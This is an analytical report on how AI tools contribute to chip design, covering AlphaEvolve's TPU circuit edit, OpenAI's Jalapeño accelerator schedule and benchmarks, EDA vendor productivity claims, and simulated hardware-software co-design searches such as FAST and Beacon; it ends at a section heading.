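Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that gives each version one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

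1. It picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these versions and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with quick tests so that bad versions fail early.
5. Promising versions go into the database.

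The database also keeps some variety, for example by keeping good programs of different lengths, because the search could otherwise get stuck making small changes to one early success. To test this process on two mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse.

AlphaEvolve started from the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the goal was to reduce its area and power without changing what it does. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the new version was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU.

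The white paper does not report how much area or power this saved. It does give figures for other uses of AlphaEvolve, such as a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, so the saving may have been too small to advertise, or Google may consider it confidential. More importantly, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the same improvement was "independently caught by downstream synthesis tools". The synthesis tool would have removed the bits anyway, so AlphaEvolve may not have made the finished chip any smaller. Cleaning up the source code early still has some value, since it gives engineers more accurate area estimates and simpler code to edit later.

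Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, makes the stronger claim that AlphaEvolve is "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, adds that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into those chips. This may be a different circuit from the one edited in 2025, because Novikov and colleagues had called that edit simple. The update is good evidence that Google's engineers use AlphaEvolve, but it gives no figures for the gain, so it is poor evidence of how much the tool helps.

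### Removing a bit and proving that nothing changed

Google has not published its circuit, but a small multiplier can illustrate this kind of edit. Suppose it multiplies two signed 4-bit numbers, *a* and *w*, each between −8 and 7. The designer has given the product eight bits, which cover −128 to 127. Seven bits would cover −64 to 63. The products run from −56 to 64, so the eighth bit is needed only for −8 × −8 = 64.

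If *w* is a neural network weight that the software rounds to a value between −7 and 7, the product always lies between −56 and 56, so the eighth bit is redundant. The new circuit calculates only seven bits. If a later part of the chip needs eight, a wire copies the leftmost of the seven, the sign bit, into the missing place.

An equivalence checker can show whether this edit is safe. Three cases illustrate what its logic solver would find.

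| *a* | *w* | Product | Old circuit | New circuit, after copying the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 00110001 | 00110001 |
| −8 | 7 | −56 | 11001000 | 11001000 |
| −8 | −8 | 64 | 01000000 | 11000000, which means −64 |

Unless the engineer adds the condition that the weight *w* is never −8, the solver returns the last row as a counterexample. The two circuits give different results only when the seventh and eighth bits of the product differ, which happens only when the product is outside −64 to 63. With the condition added, no input gives such a product, and the proof succeeds.

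The proof depends on that condition. If a later software change allows a weight of −8, the chip will occasionally turn 64 into −64, and no one can add the missing bit after manufacture. Someone therefore has to confirm that the condition will hold for the life of the chip.

The bits AlphaEvolve found were probably redundant in a way that was visible in the circuit itself, since Google's tools found the same ones. A synthesis tool can remove a bit if the circuit shows that it is redundant, but it cannot account for how software will round the weights unless an engineer specifies this. An AI system could add more by finding savings that depend on how the chip will be used, but those savings also need the most careful human review.

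### The arithmetic units in Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an accelerator that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI has working samples, and Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that production will increase gradually during 2027. The chip's matrix engine multiplies matrices, and its SIMD units apply the same operation to many numbers at once. OpenAI told Shan, Xie and Nanos that AI assistance had reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and the area of the SIMD units by 8%.

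An area saving means little unless the speed is also known, because a synthesis tool can shrink most circuits if it is allowed to make them slower. Roy and colleagues therefore compared adders at equal delay. OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature or manufacturing variation behind its figures. It said that the AI-assisted blocks were faster and used less power than the initial blocks, so they probably were not made smaller by sacrificing speed or power. But "initial blocks" could mean anything from a first draft to a carefully tuned design.

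OpenAI gave a much larger figure at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors, in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that one slide listed measured gains in power, performance and area (PPA) over a human baseline, including 56% on a BF16 (bfloat16) multiplier. The report does not specify which of these the 56% refers to, or whether it combines them, and it does not describe the human baseline.

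Without those details, the 56% reduction is hard to interpret. EDA companies sell multipliers that specialists have tuned for decades. Making one of those 56% smaller at the same speed would be extraordinary, but the same reduction from an engineer's first attempt in XLS, the hardware language OpenAI used, would be much less surprising.

The 56% saving for the BF16 multiplier and the 10% saving for the matrix engine may be largely unrelated. Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño's matrix engine uses MXFP formats, in which groups of small numbers share a scale factor, so the BF16 multiplier may belong to another part of the chip. If the BF16 multipliers are in the matrix engine, the 56% is an area saving, and nothing else in the engine changed, they must have taken up about 18% of the original engine (0.18 × 56% ≈ 10%). That is plausible, because a matrix engine also contains adders, storage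 and wiring.

In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), recorded shortly before Jalapeño's tape-out, the company's president Greg Brockman said that its models had achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. "Massive" overstates reductions of 8% and 10%, though these are still good results if experts had optimised the blocks first. The word would fit the multiplier if its 56% figure refers to area.

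Brockman did not think the models had found anything that human designers could not have. When OpenAI's experts reviewed an optimisation, they usually said that it was already on their list but that they would have needed another month to get to it. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports his phrase "20 things" as meaning that the models had found about twenty such improvements, though he may have meant that an idea was behind twenty others on the list.

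An extra month is valuable just before tape-out, because any improvement that misses the deadline has to wait for a later version of the chip. Brockman said that as one deadline approached, the team let the optimisations keep running and looked at the results afterwards. This fits with OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which says that work on the arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing power into the chip on schedule. The models' main contribution was therefore probably speed. It is unclear how much of the saving a conventional optimisation program could have found with the same amount of computing.

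### Why arithmetic circuits came first

Small arithmetic circuits come close to meeting all of Wei's conditions for a task that suits automation, partly because their specification is so clear. Once engineers have settled the number format and rounding rules, there is little left to misinterpret, whereas a cache or a network controller can behave correctly in many different ways.

Arithmetic circuits for AI are also easy to check because they work with short numbers. A bfloat16 multiplier takes two 16-bit inputs, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible pairs. At a million pairs a second, a computer could test them all in 72 minutes, whereas testing every pair of 32-bit inputs is impractical. Simple arithmetic units also keep little or no information from one calculation to the next, so they avoid most of the difficulties of checking circuits with memory.

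A mistake in a small circuit is also easier to contain than one in a new architecture, which affects everything around it, including the software. If the new circuit has the same inputs, outputs and timing as the old one, engineers can swap it in without changing the rest of the chip, and restore the old one if something goes wrong before tape-out.

AI chips repeat the same arithmetic circuit many times. Google's Norm Jouppi describes a TPU matrix unit as a 256-by-256 grid that contains only multipliers, adders and storage elements. The grid has 65,536 cells, so removing one stored bit from each removes 65,536 storage elements.

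Removing a bit from a multiplier's input saves even more. In *Inside an AI Chip*, Reiner Pope of the chip company MatX shows that multiplying a *p*-bit number by a *q*-bit number and adding the product to a running total takes *p* × *q* full adders, small circuits that each add three binary digits. Cutting one of two 8-bit inputs to 7 bits reduces the count from 64 to 56, which saves 12.5% per cell and more than half a million full adders across the grid. Few other parts of a chip would justify days of searching for such a small change.

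### From one block to the whole chip

A block's saving counts towards the whole chip only in proportion to the block's size:

chip saving = block's share of the chip × saving within the block

The 13,000 AI-designed circuits in NVIDIA's Hopper chips probably save very little area. NVIDIA illustrates its method with a 64-bit adder that covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.41 square millimetres. If each was also 25% smaller than the circuit it replaced, they would save about 0.14 square millimetres. That is about 0.02% of the 814-square-millimetre H100, the best-known Hopper chip. The real circuits vary in size, and NVIDIA's example may not use Hopper's manufacturing process. But even if the circuits averaged ten times the size of the example, they would save less than 0.2% of the chip's area.

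The adders could matter more for speed. The slowest path on a chip limits how fast its clock can run, and that path often goes through an adder. A faster adder might then allow a higher clock speed, or smaller gates that use less power elsewhere on the path. But it would make no difference if another path was just as slow.

Jalapeño's savings apply to much larger blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that the matrix engines originally took up 30% of the chip and the SIMD units 10%. The chip would then shrink by 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 3.8%. That would make each piece of silicon slightly cheaper but not reduce the cost of the memory packaged with it.

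OpenAI used the space for more computing power instead. Making each matrix engine 10% smaller leaves room for about 11% more engines in the same area. This helps when a language model reads a long prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It helps much less when the model writes its answer, a stage that OpenAI says depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. OpenAI reports that the whole chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, and savings of this size can explain only a small part of that advantage.

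## Company reports: design schedules and use by engineers

OpenAI says that AI also sped up Jalapeño's development, and that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Synopsys and its customers report large time savings from AI tools. Such savings could matter more than a smaller multiplier, because a company that designs chips faster can improve them more often. But nearly all the figures come from companies that make, sell or use the tools, and hardly any include a comparison with similar work done without AI.

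### When the nine months began

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had developed its Jalapeño chip in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced custom chip. The nine months ended at tape-out in November 2025, but their starting point is less clear. OpenAI counted from "initial design" in the June announcement, while its engineers counted from the initial RTL at Hot Chips in August, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months to tape-out, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

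| Date | Event | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | 0 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about 4 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | about 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI shows working samples | 23 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results; a revised version, B0, is at the factory | 25 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 29 |
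| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | about 40 |

The February date is an inference from counting back nine months from tape-out. If it is right, OpenAI had already spent about seven months hiring people and choosing an architecture before then, so both counts can be correct. A summary line in the June announcement, "from design to production in nine months", is wrong because OpenAI still had only engineering samples in August.

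The date of the first samples is uncertain too. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had spent three months testing real silicon, so the samples would have arrived around May. OpenAI's Hot Chips timeline shows its coding agent, Codex, running in early 2026. These dates are hard to reconcile unless Codex first ran on something other than the finished chip.

### Comparing like with like

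The analyst firm Futurum Group writes in *Jalapeño in Nine Months* that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out "is considered fast" for a leading AI accelerator. It gives no data for this range, so the range is best treated as a rule of thumb. It is at least twice as long as OpenAI's nine months, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts from the RTL rather than from the concept.

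| Counted from | Months to tape-out | Months to planned first deployment |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | 16 | 29 |
| Architecture concept | about 12 | about 25 |
| First RTL | 9 | 22 |

Jalapeño took about 12 months from concept, 6 to 12 months less than Futurum's range. That is still very fast for a company designing its first chip.

Jalapeño's speed advantage at tape-out mostly disappears by the time the chip reaches a data centre. Krishna and colleagues say that bringing a leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months. Jalapeño's 25 months from concept to planned deployment, or 29 from first hiring, fall in the middle of that range. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI will have only a limited number of systems at first, with more capacity to follow in 2027.

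NVIDIA's newest generation of AI chips, Rubin, taped out in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers by August 2026, when OpenAI was still testing Jalapeño samples. However, they think OpenAI's software was maturing faster, because OpenAI had let them benchmark Jalapeño and NVIDIA had not yet let them benchmark Rubin.

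### What else made Jalapeño quick

OpenAI credits the nine months to close collaboration between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's skill at turning a design into silicon, and its own AI models. It has not said how many months each saved.

Broadcom probably saved OpenAI a lot of time. Futurum notes that Broadcom has spent a decade developing packaging methods for custom accelerators, much of that time on Google's TPUs, and that it also makes the network switches that connect Jalapeño chips to each other. OpenAI didn't have to develop any of this itself. Futurum concludes that the project shows a nine-month cycle is possible but not "portable", because a company that lacked such a partner, or didn't know its own workloads as well as OpenAI does, would probably return to the usual schedule.

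Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily, hired a very strong team and made pragmatic design decisions. Starting from scratch may also have helped, because the chip did not have to run software written for an older version.

The best description of the AI itself comes from Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work. Futurum quotes him as saying that his engineers start "hundreds" of agents, which work overnight on verification, late signals and circuit area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, adjust the tool settings and run the job again. An agent can retry a failed run during the night, whereas an engineer working alone might not discover the failure until morning.

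OpenAI used some of this speed to keep improving the design. Its engineers said at Hot Chips that they made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, when a team stops editing the hardware code so that layout and final checks can finish. Late changes are normally risky because engineers have to verify the circuit again, but faster checks let the team make more of them. The team may therefore have used some of the time saved to make a better chip instead of taping out earlier, in which case the schedule reflects only part of what AI contributed.

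Shan and colleagues take the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. Ho's account makes that likely, but the timeline alone can't show it, because a rich company with an expert partner might have been almost as quick without AI. OpenAI's most specific estimate is Brockman's remark that its experts would have needed another month to reach the circuit improvements its models found.

### Jalapeño's performance

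OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for running language models, and compared it with systems from NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

| Model | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | Same, NVIDIA | Shortest time for a full answer, Jalapeño | Same, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
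| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt and answered 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI also reports 104 times the throughput for DeepSeek R1, measured at the highest speed per user that the NVIDIA system can reach. That ratio is a poor guide to normal use, because at that speed the NVIDIA system produces only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, about 1% of its peak efficiency.

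The per-watt figures are calculated from each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the NVIDIA chips. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's sustained power at 550 watts or less in these tests but published no matching measurement for the NVIDIA chips, so the ratio based on power actually used could be higher or lower.

Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' answers on a set of maths problems were as accurate as on NVIDIA chips. They also list several reasons for caution:

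- **Source of the figures:** OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests.
- **Workload:** A single prompt and answer is easy to tune for. AI agents have long conversations with many turns, which put more strain on the software that stores and reuses earlier results. OpenAI had no results yet on SemiAnalysis's benchmark for this kind of work.
- **Models:** NVIDIA and AMD have published results for newer and larger models, which are harder to get running on a new chip.
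- **Memory:** Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer generation of fast memory than Blackwell's.

The memory caveat matters most because fetching data from memory largely determines how fast a chip can generate an answer. Rubin also uses HBM4, so it is the fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results from July, but about the same number per dollar.

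Jalapeño was at a disadvantage because OpenAI had not yet added speculative decoding to it. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which saves a lot of time. When the NVIDIA system used it on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to make Jalapeño considerably cheaper to run.

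Jalapeño therefore looks like a very good chip, but its performance can't be credited to AI design alone. OpenAI bought faster memory, built the chip only for running models, not training them, and gave each group of processor cores its own nearby slice of memory so that data travels less. Performance also depends on software, including kernels that AI wrote for the finished chip. The AI-assisted area savings in the arithmetic units are small by comparison. AI may have helped OpenAI's architects choose among designs, but OpenAI has not published what they would have chosen without it, and the same team has not designed a version of Jalapeño without AI for comparison.

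### What the tool vendors report

Most chip companies will get AI through their EDA software. For several years, Synopsys has sold DSO.ai, which searches for better settings for synthesis and layout tools. Tom's Hardware reports that customers have used it in more than 100 production tape-outs, and that Synopsys claims more than threefold productivity gains and power reductions of up to 25%. The tape-outs show that engineers trust the tool with real products, but not how long the same chips would have taken without it. The 25% power reduction is a best case.

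Synopsys says that its AI tools roughly doubled AMD's productivity in design and verification, halved the time to signoff, let engineers explore 25% more options and cut overall design costs by a factor of five. It published these figures when the World Economic Forum gave the two companies an award for their use of AI. Synopsys does not describe the projects, the starting point or any comparison group.

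The fivefold saving is hard to reconcile with the doubling of productivity. If engineers are twice as productive, their time costs half as much for the same work. For the total to fall to a fifth, engineers' time could have made up at most 40% of the original cost, and at that share everything else, including software licences and computing, would have had to become free. The cost figure probably refers to a narrower task than the design of a whole chip.

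Synopsys has since moved from tuning settings to agents, which it sells under the name AgentEngineer. In July 2026, it announced an agent system, developed with Microsoft, that finds the causes of failed tests (Synopsys, 2026). In "early evaluations", each round of debugging took 25% to 40% less time. Synopsys describes no control group, and AMD was still evaluating the system. For layout, Synopsys reported only that results had "improved".

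A 40% saving in debugging time shortens a chip project by much less than 40%. Siemens EDA puts verification at 49% of project time for custom chips. If debugging takes half of that, the saving is 0.49 × 0.5 × 40%, or about 10% of the project, and about 6% at the lower figure. On a project of 18 to 24 months, that is between one and two and a half months. The saving would be smaller if the team had to wait for something else anyway, such as layout.

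In September, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that the company planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026. Cadence sells competing products, including the optimiser Cerebrus and the agent system ChipStack, and the startup ChipAgents sells agents for design and verification. Numbers of customers or tape-outs help to measure how widely engineers use such tools, but not how much time the tools save.

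On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools (Synopsys, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), engineers will give agents a design goal, and the agents will run the tools, read the results, change the design and repeat. This process is similar to the one Ho described at OpenAI, but it is offered to other chip companies.

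*AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026) reports that Brockman aims to shorten the design process by weeks or even months. That is more modest than the claims in headlines about Jalapeño. Engineers will still have to approve the result, and Synopsys's conventional tools will run the final checks, which is sensible because a language model's assessment of its own design is weak evidence that the design works. OpenAI will pay a subscription to train the model on the tools, and the two companies will share the revenue when customers use it. Some chip companies have begun early tests, but neither OpenAI nor Synopsys has published results.

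| Product | Reported result or aim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | More than 100 production tape-outs; productivity more than tripled; up to 25% less power | No comparison group reported |
| Synopsys's AI tools at AMD | Productivity doubled, time to signoff halved, design cost cut fivefold | No baseline or comparison group described |
| AgentEngineer for debugging | Debugging rounds 25% to 40% shorter | Early evaluations, no control group described |
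| GPT-Synopsys | Aim of saving weeks or months | No results yet |

Synopsys has published at least one recent result with an explicit comparison, but it compares one AI model with another. EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification* (2026) reports that a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model, trained further for verification, beat an unnamed leading model by 11% on a measure of test coverage. This helps a customer choose between models but doesn't show how either compares with an engineer using ordinary tools.

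### Most projects still run late

The Siemens EDA survey of chip projects provides a rough baseline. In the 2024 edition, 75% of projects were behind schedule, compared with about two-thirds historically, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Some of that rise may reflect a change in how the survey recruited participants. Siemens EDA advises caution about this change in *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026).

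Siemens EDA reports in the 2026 edition that most projects were still late and that first-silicon success had fallen to 5%. Yet 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond trials or pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining the results.

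These numbers do not show that AI delays projects. The survey first asked about AI in 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison, and many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify. Harry Foster, who runs the study, doubts that any single cause explains the fall in first-silicon success, and Siemens EDA makes no causal claim about it.

Lateness is also a poor measure of speed because it depends on the plan. A team that takes 12 months on a project planned for 10 is late, even though it finishes sooner than a team that takes 18 months as planned. If managers expect AI to save time and set tighter deadlines, more projects could finish late even while taking less time.

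Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that AI has already halved development time across the industry. Engineers say AI makes them more productive and speeds up debugging, and they may well be right about their own tasks. But an agent that finishes one block in half the time does little to prevent problems in system-level interactions, where Siemens EDA sees much of the remaining risk.

A design error that reaches the fabricated chip can also cancel out time saved earlier. An extra stepping takes more than three months to fabricate on an advanced process, so a team that finishes its design three months early and then needs one has gained nothing. Claims of faster tape-outs should therefore include the number of steppings needed for production.

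By this standard Jalapeño has done well so far. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first-silicon success fell especially sharply up to 2024 among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had started designing their own chips. OpenAI is also new to chip design, but its first samples ran language models at the intended speed and power. It still ordered a revised version, the B0 stepping, which Shan and colleagues expect to do about 25% more work per watt. If OpenAI ships B0, Jalapeño would probably not count as a first-silicon success in the survey, even if the revision only improved the chip and didn't fix a fault.

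### Where engineers find AI useful now

Igor Markov gave Tom's Hardware examples of useful AI that are much more modest than a chip developed in nine months. In one, engineers sometimes describe the geometry of a chip's metal power network in ordinary English, and someone has to convert the description into a form that the tools can read. AI has cut that step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though an engineer still has to check the output.

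He is more optimistic about agents that supervise the whole design process and decide, for example, whether a long run will fail and should be restarted, which can save days. But he warns that such control only multiplies the quality of the underlying tools: "If you take a zero multiplied by something, you get a zero." He also questions whether a method that works in five cases will work in general, and the same question applies to the vendors' "early evaluations".

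Markov sees AI as making existing teams more productive rather than smaller. Borivoje Nikolić, a chip researcher at Berkeley, expects engineers to spend the time they save exploring designs they would not otherwise have tried. If he is right, productivity could double while schedules barely change. OpenAI's team similarly used faster checks to keep changing Jalapeño until the last day.

Nikolić and his colleague Sagar Karandikar used ArchAgent, a system built on AlphaEvolve, for such exploration. It designs rules for which data a processor should discard when its cache, the small fast memory close to the cores, is full. In two days it found a rule whose speedup on Google's multi-core workloads was 5.3% better than the best previous rule's. On a set of older, heavily studied single-core benchmarks, it needed 18 days to gain another 0.9%. Unlike most of the vendors' figures, these have a clear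 and strong baseline. The gains also seem to shrink quickly where people have already worked hard. Karandikar says the work still took "a lot of human guidance", with people supplying the high-level ideas and the model working out the details.

### How to measure the time saved

Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip, already deep in development, arrives faster than Jalapeño. A shorter schedule would not be conclusive evidence that the AI tools had improved, because the second chip starts with an experienced team, a working architecture and existing software. It should take less time to develop even if the tools have not improved.

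A proper test would assign AI at random to some projects and not others. With whole chips, this would take far too many projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

projects, where σ is the standard deviation of project length (how much similar projects usually vary) and δ is the time saved. If similar projects vary by 4 months and AI saves 3, each group needs about 28 chips. No company designs 56 comparable leading-edge chips at once.

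Blocks are more practical, because a large chip has dozens of them. If the time to finish similar blocks varies by 30% and AI saves 25%, about 23 blocks per group would be enough to detect the saving, and one or two large chips could supply them. The company would pair similar blocks and choose one in each pair at random to be designed with AI. Both teams would have the same specification, EDA licences and computing budget, and engineers would switch between groups so that the best engineers were not all in one group.

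The company would also have to set the start and end points in advance. The clock could start when the specification is ready and stop when the block passes signoff and a set of tests that neither team has seen. Working hours should include the time people spend setting up agents and reviewing their output. The company would need to record each block's power, performance and area, along with any bugs found later, because a team can finish sooner by delivering a worse circuit.

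This would still not measure the effect on the tape-out date, because a chip is finished only when its slowest block is, and some faults appear only when the blocks are joined. To measure the effect on whole projects, Synopsys and OpenAI could give a random half of the applicants on the GPT-Synopsys waiting list access now and the rest access a year later. They could then compare how far ahead of or behind schedule each project was, using the schedule its managers set before they applied. With enough applicants, the delay would create a comparison group at little extra cost.

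## Designing chips, software and models together

Finishing a chip sooner helps little if the chip is poorly suited to the programs it will run. Co-design tries to fit the chip, the software and the AI model to one another. Automated searches have found designs with two to four times the performance per watt of an existing accelerator, but only in simulation. Evidence from running hardware is stronger, and most of it concerns AI-written software for existing chips.

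### Three sets of choices

The chip has some number of arithmetic units, some amount of memory and a network that joins them. The mapping is the software's plan for a calculation: which unit does which part, in what order, and what data stays on the chip in the meantime. The AI model has its own layers, sizes and number formats. Treated as one problem, the task is to

minimise cost(chip, mapping, model)

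while keeping the chip's area and power below set limits and the model's accuracy above another. The cost can be energy, money or time per answer.

Usually one team designs the model and another designs the chip, and the two can be poorly matched. EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition models, uses a thin type of filter that needs 8 to 9 times fewer operations than an ordinary one. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest EfficientNet on Google's TPU v3. The thin filters made up 5% of the arithmetic but took 65% of the time, because they can fill at most 9 of every 128 places in the TPU's grid of multipliers. One remedy is to change the model, as a later version, EfficientNet-X, did by putting some of the ordinary filters back. Another is to build a chip with smaller grids.

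### Why the best chip depends on the workload

Engineers estimate which part of a chip will hold a program back with the roofline model. A chip can fetch data while it calculates, so the slower of the two activities sets the minimum time:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes fetched ÷ memory bandwidth)

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for example, has a peak speed of 13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 × 10¹² bytes per second, according to ServeTheHome. Suppose it runs a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, which take up 50 gigabytes. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations in total.

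| Task | Operations | Time for the arithmetic | Time to fetch the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 119 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Generating one token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.015 ms | 3.2 ms |

The chip can process all 8,000 of the prompt's tokens together, so it fetches each weight once and uses it for every token. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, fetching every weight again for each. Doubling the arithmetic units would therefore halve only the time to process the prompt, and doubling the memory bandwidth would halve only the time to generate the answer.

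Serving many users at once helps because the chip can fetch the weights once to produce a token for each user. In this example, with about 218 users, the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. The true balance point is higher because the chip must also fetch each conversation's stored intermediate results (the KV cache), which users cannot share. The calculation also ignores delays between chips. OpenAI acknowledges that its real system generates tokens well below the rate that memory bandwidth alone would allow.

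Google now makes separate chips for training and serving models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the training chip, TPU 8t, has 25% more peak arithmetic than the serving chip, TPU 8i, while TPU 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory. At peak, TPU 8t can do about 1,930 operations for each byte it fetches, compared with about 1,170 for TPU 8i and about 870 for Jalapeño.

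OpenAI considered going further and using separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers. It decided against this because the mix of work keeps changing and idle chips still draw power. Separate chips would also have to send each conversation's stored data over the network between stages. Jalapeño handles both stages and switches off the blocks that a stage does not need.

### Searching for an architecture in simulation

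Zhang and colleagues built FAST, an early system that searches jointly for a chip design and a way to map an AI model onto it, without changing the model. It chooses 16 properties of the chip, such as the size of its multiplier grids and memories, which allow about 10¹³ designs. A mid-sized model also has roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to map its layers and 10³⁰⁰ ways to keep data on the chip between layers, for a total of more than 10²³⁰⁰ combinations.

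In each trial, an optimiser proposes a chip, a simulator searches for a good mapping of every layer, and a solver selects which data to keep on the chip. Each search runs 5,000 trials, each taking ten minutes to two hours.

FAST's designs averaged 3.7 times the performance per watt of TPU v3 when each AI model had its own chip. A single chip designed for five models achieved 2.4 times. These figures use each chip's maximum rated power and assume that the FAST designs and TPU v3 are made with the same manufacturing process.

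FAST found two very different chip designs for the largest EfficientNet. On TPU v3, this model does only 63 operations per byte fetched from memory, but the chip needs 137 to keep its arithmetic units busy. FAST-Large has 128 megabytes of shared on-chip memory, four times as much as TPU v3. Keeping intermediate results there raises the ratio to 383, above the 292 that its own arithmetic units need. FAST-Small has about a quarter of TPU v3's arithmetic capacity and half its memory bandwidth, so a ratio of 73 is enough. Both designs achieve 3.9 times TPU v3's performance per watt, but FAST-Large has a latency of 11 milliseconds and FAST-Small has a latency of 265.

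FAST-Large is also the best argument for searching over hardware and software together. Its extra memory helps only if the software keeps data there, and the software has little room to do so without that memory. Removing either one cut performance per watt roughly in half, so an engineer who tested the larger memory with the old software would have rejected it.

The comparison with TPU v3 has weaknesses. The simulator's performance predictions for real TPU v3 chips were off by about 8% on average and tended to be too high, so Zhang and colleagues sensibly compared their designs with a simulated TPU v3. This cancels the error only if the simulator overestimates the performance of very different chips by as much. FAST's designs also lack some of TPU v3's features, including support for training across thousands of chips, and leaving these out may account for part of the gain.

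Newer systems use language models to reduce the number of trials. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) applies them to accelerators made of chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon joined in one package. A design can have from 1 to 256 chiplets. Each chiplet has 96 possible configurations, which vary in the amount of arithmetic and memory and in whether weights or partial results stay in place during a calculation. There are another 1,400 combinations of bandwidth and ways for the software to divide the work. With eight chiplets, that makes about 10¹⁹ possible designs.

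Beacon's agents read the simulator's full report on each design, whereas most search programs use only the final score. One agent finds the layers that cause trouble, another works out why, and a third proposes a change to the hardware. In a small demonstration with 324 designs, a language model found the best one in 5 trials, while Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores, needed 86. The optimiser tried a large arithmetic unit with too little memory, which scored very badly, and then avoided large arithmetic units for dozens of trials. The language model had the report, which showed what each part of the calculation needed.

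Li and colleagues gave Beacon and three other search methods 100 trials each, using a modified version of a chiplet simulator called GEMINI. They scored designs by multiplying delay, energy and manufacturing cost, with a penalty for missing the target amount of computing power, so a lower score is better. Beacon's score was 79% lower than the best rival's for a small accelerator, 77% lower for a medium one and 25% lower for a large one. A 77% reduction in the score is equivalent to cutting delay, energy and cost by 39% each, and a 25% reduction to cutting each by 9%.

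These are still good results, but they apply to short searches, and the rival methods often need thousands of trials. The rival methods also had less time. Beacon's agents spent 11.6 hours of a 46-hour run thinking, and the other methods could have used that time to run about a third more trials. Li and colleagues compared Beacon only with other search programs, so the results do not show whether it can design a better chip than an experienced architect.

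### When the simulator is wrong

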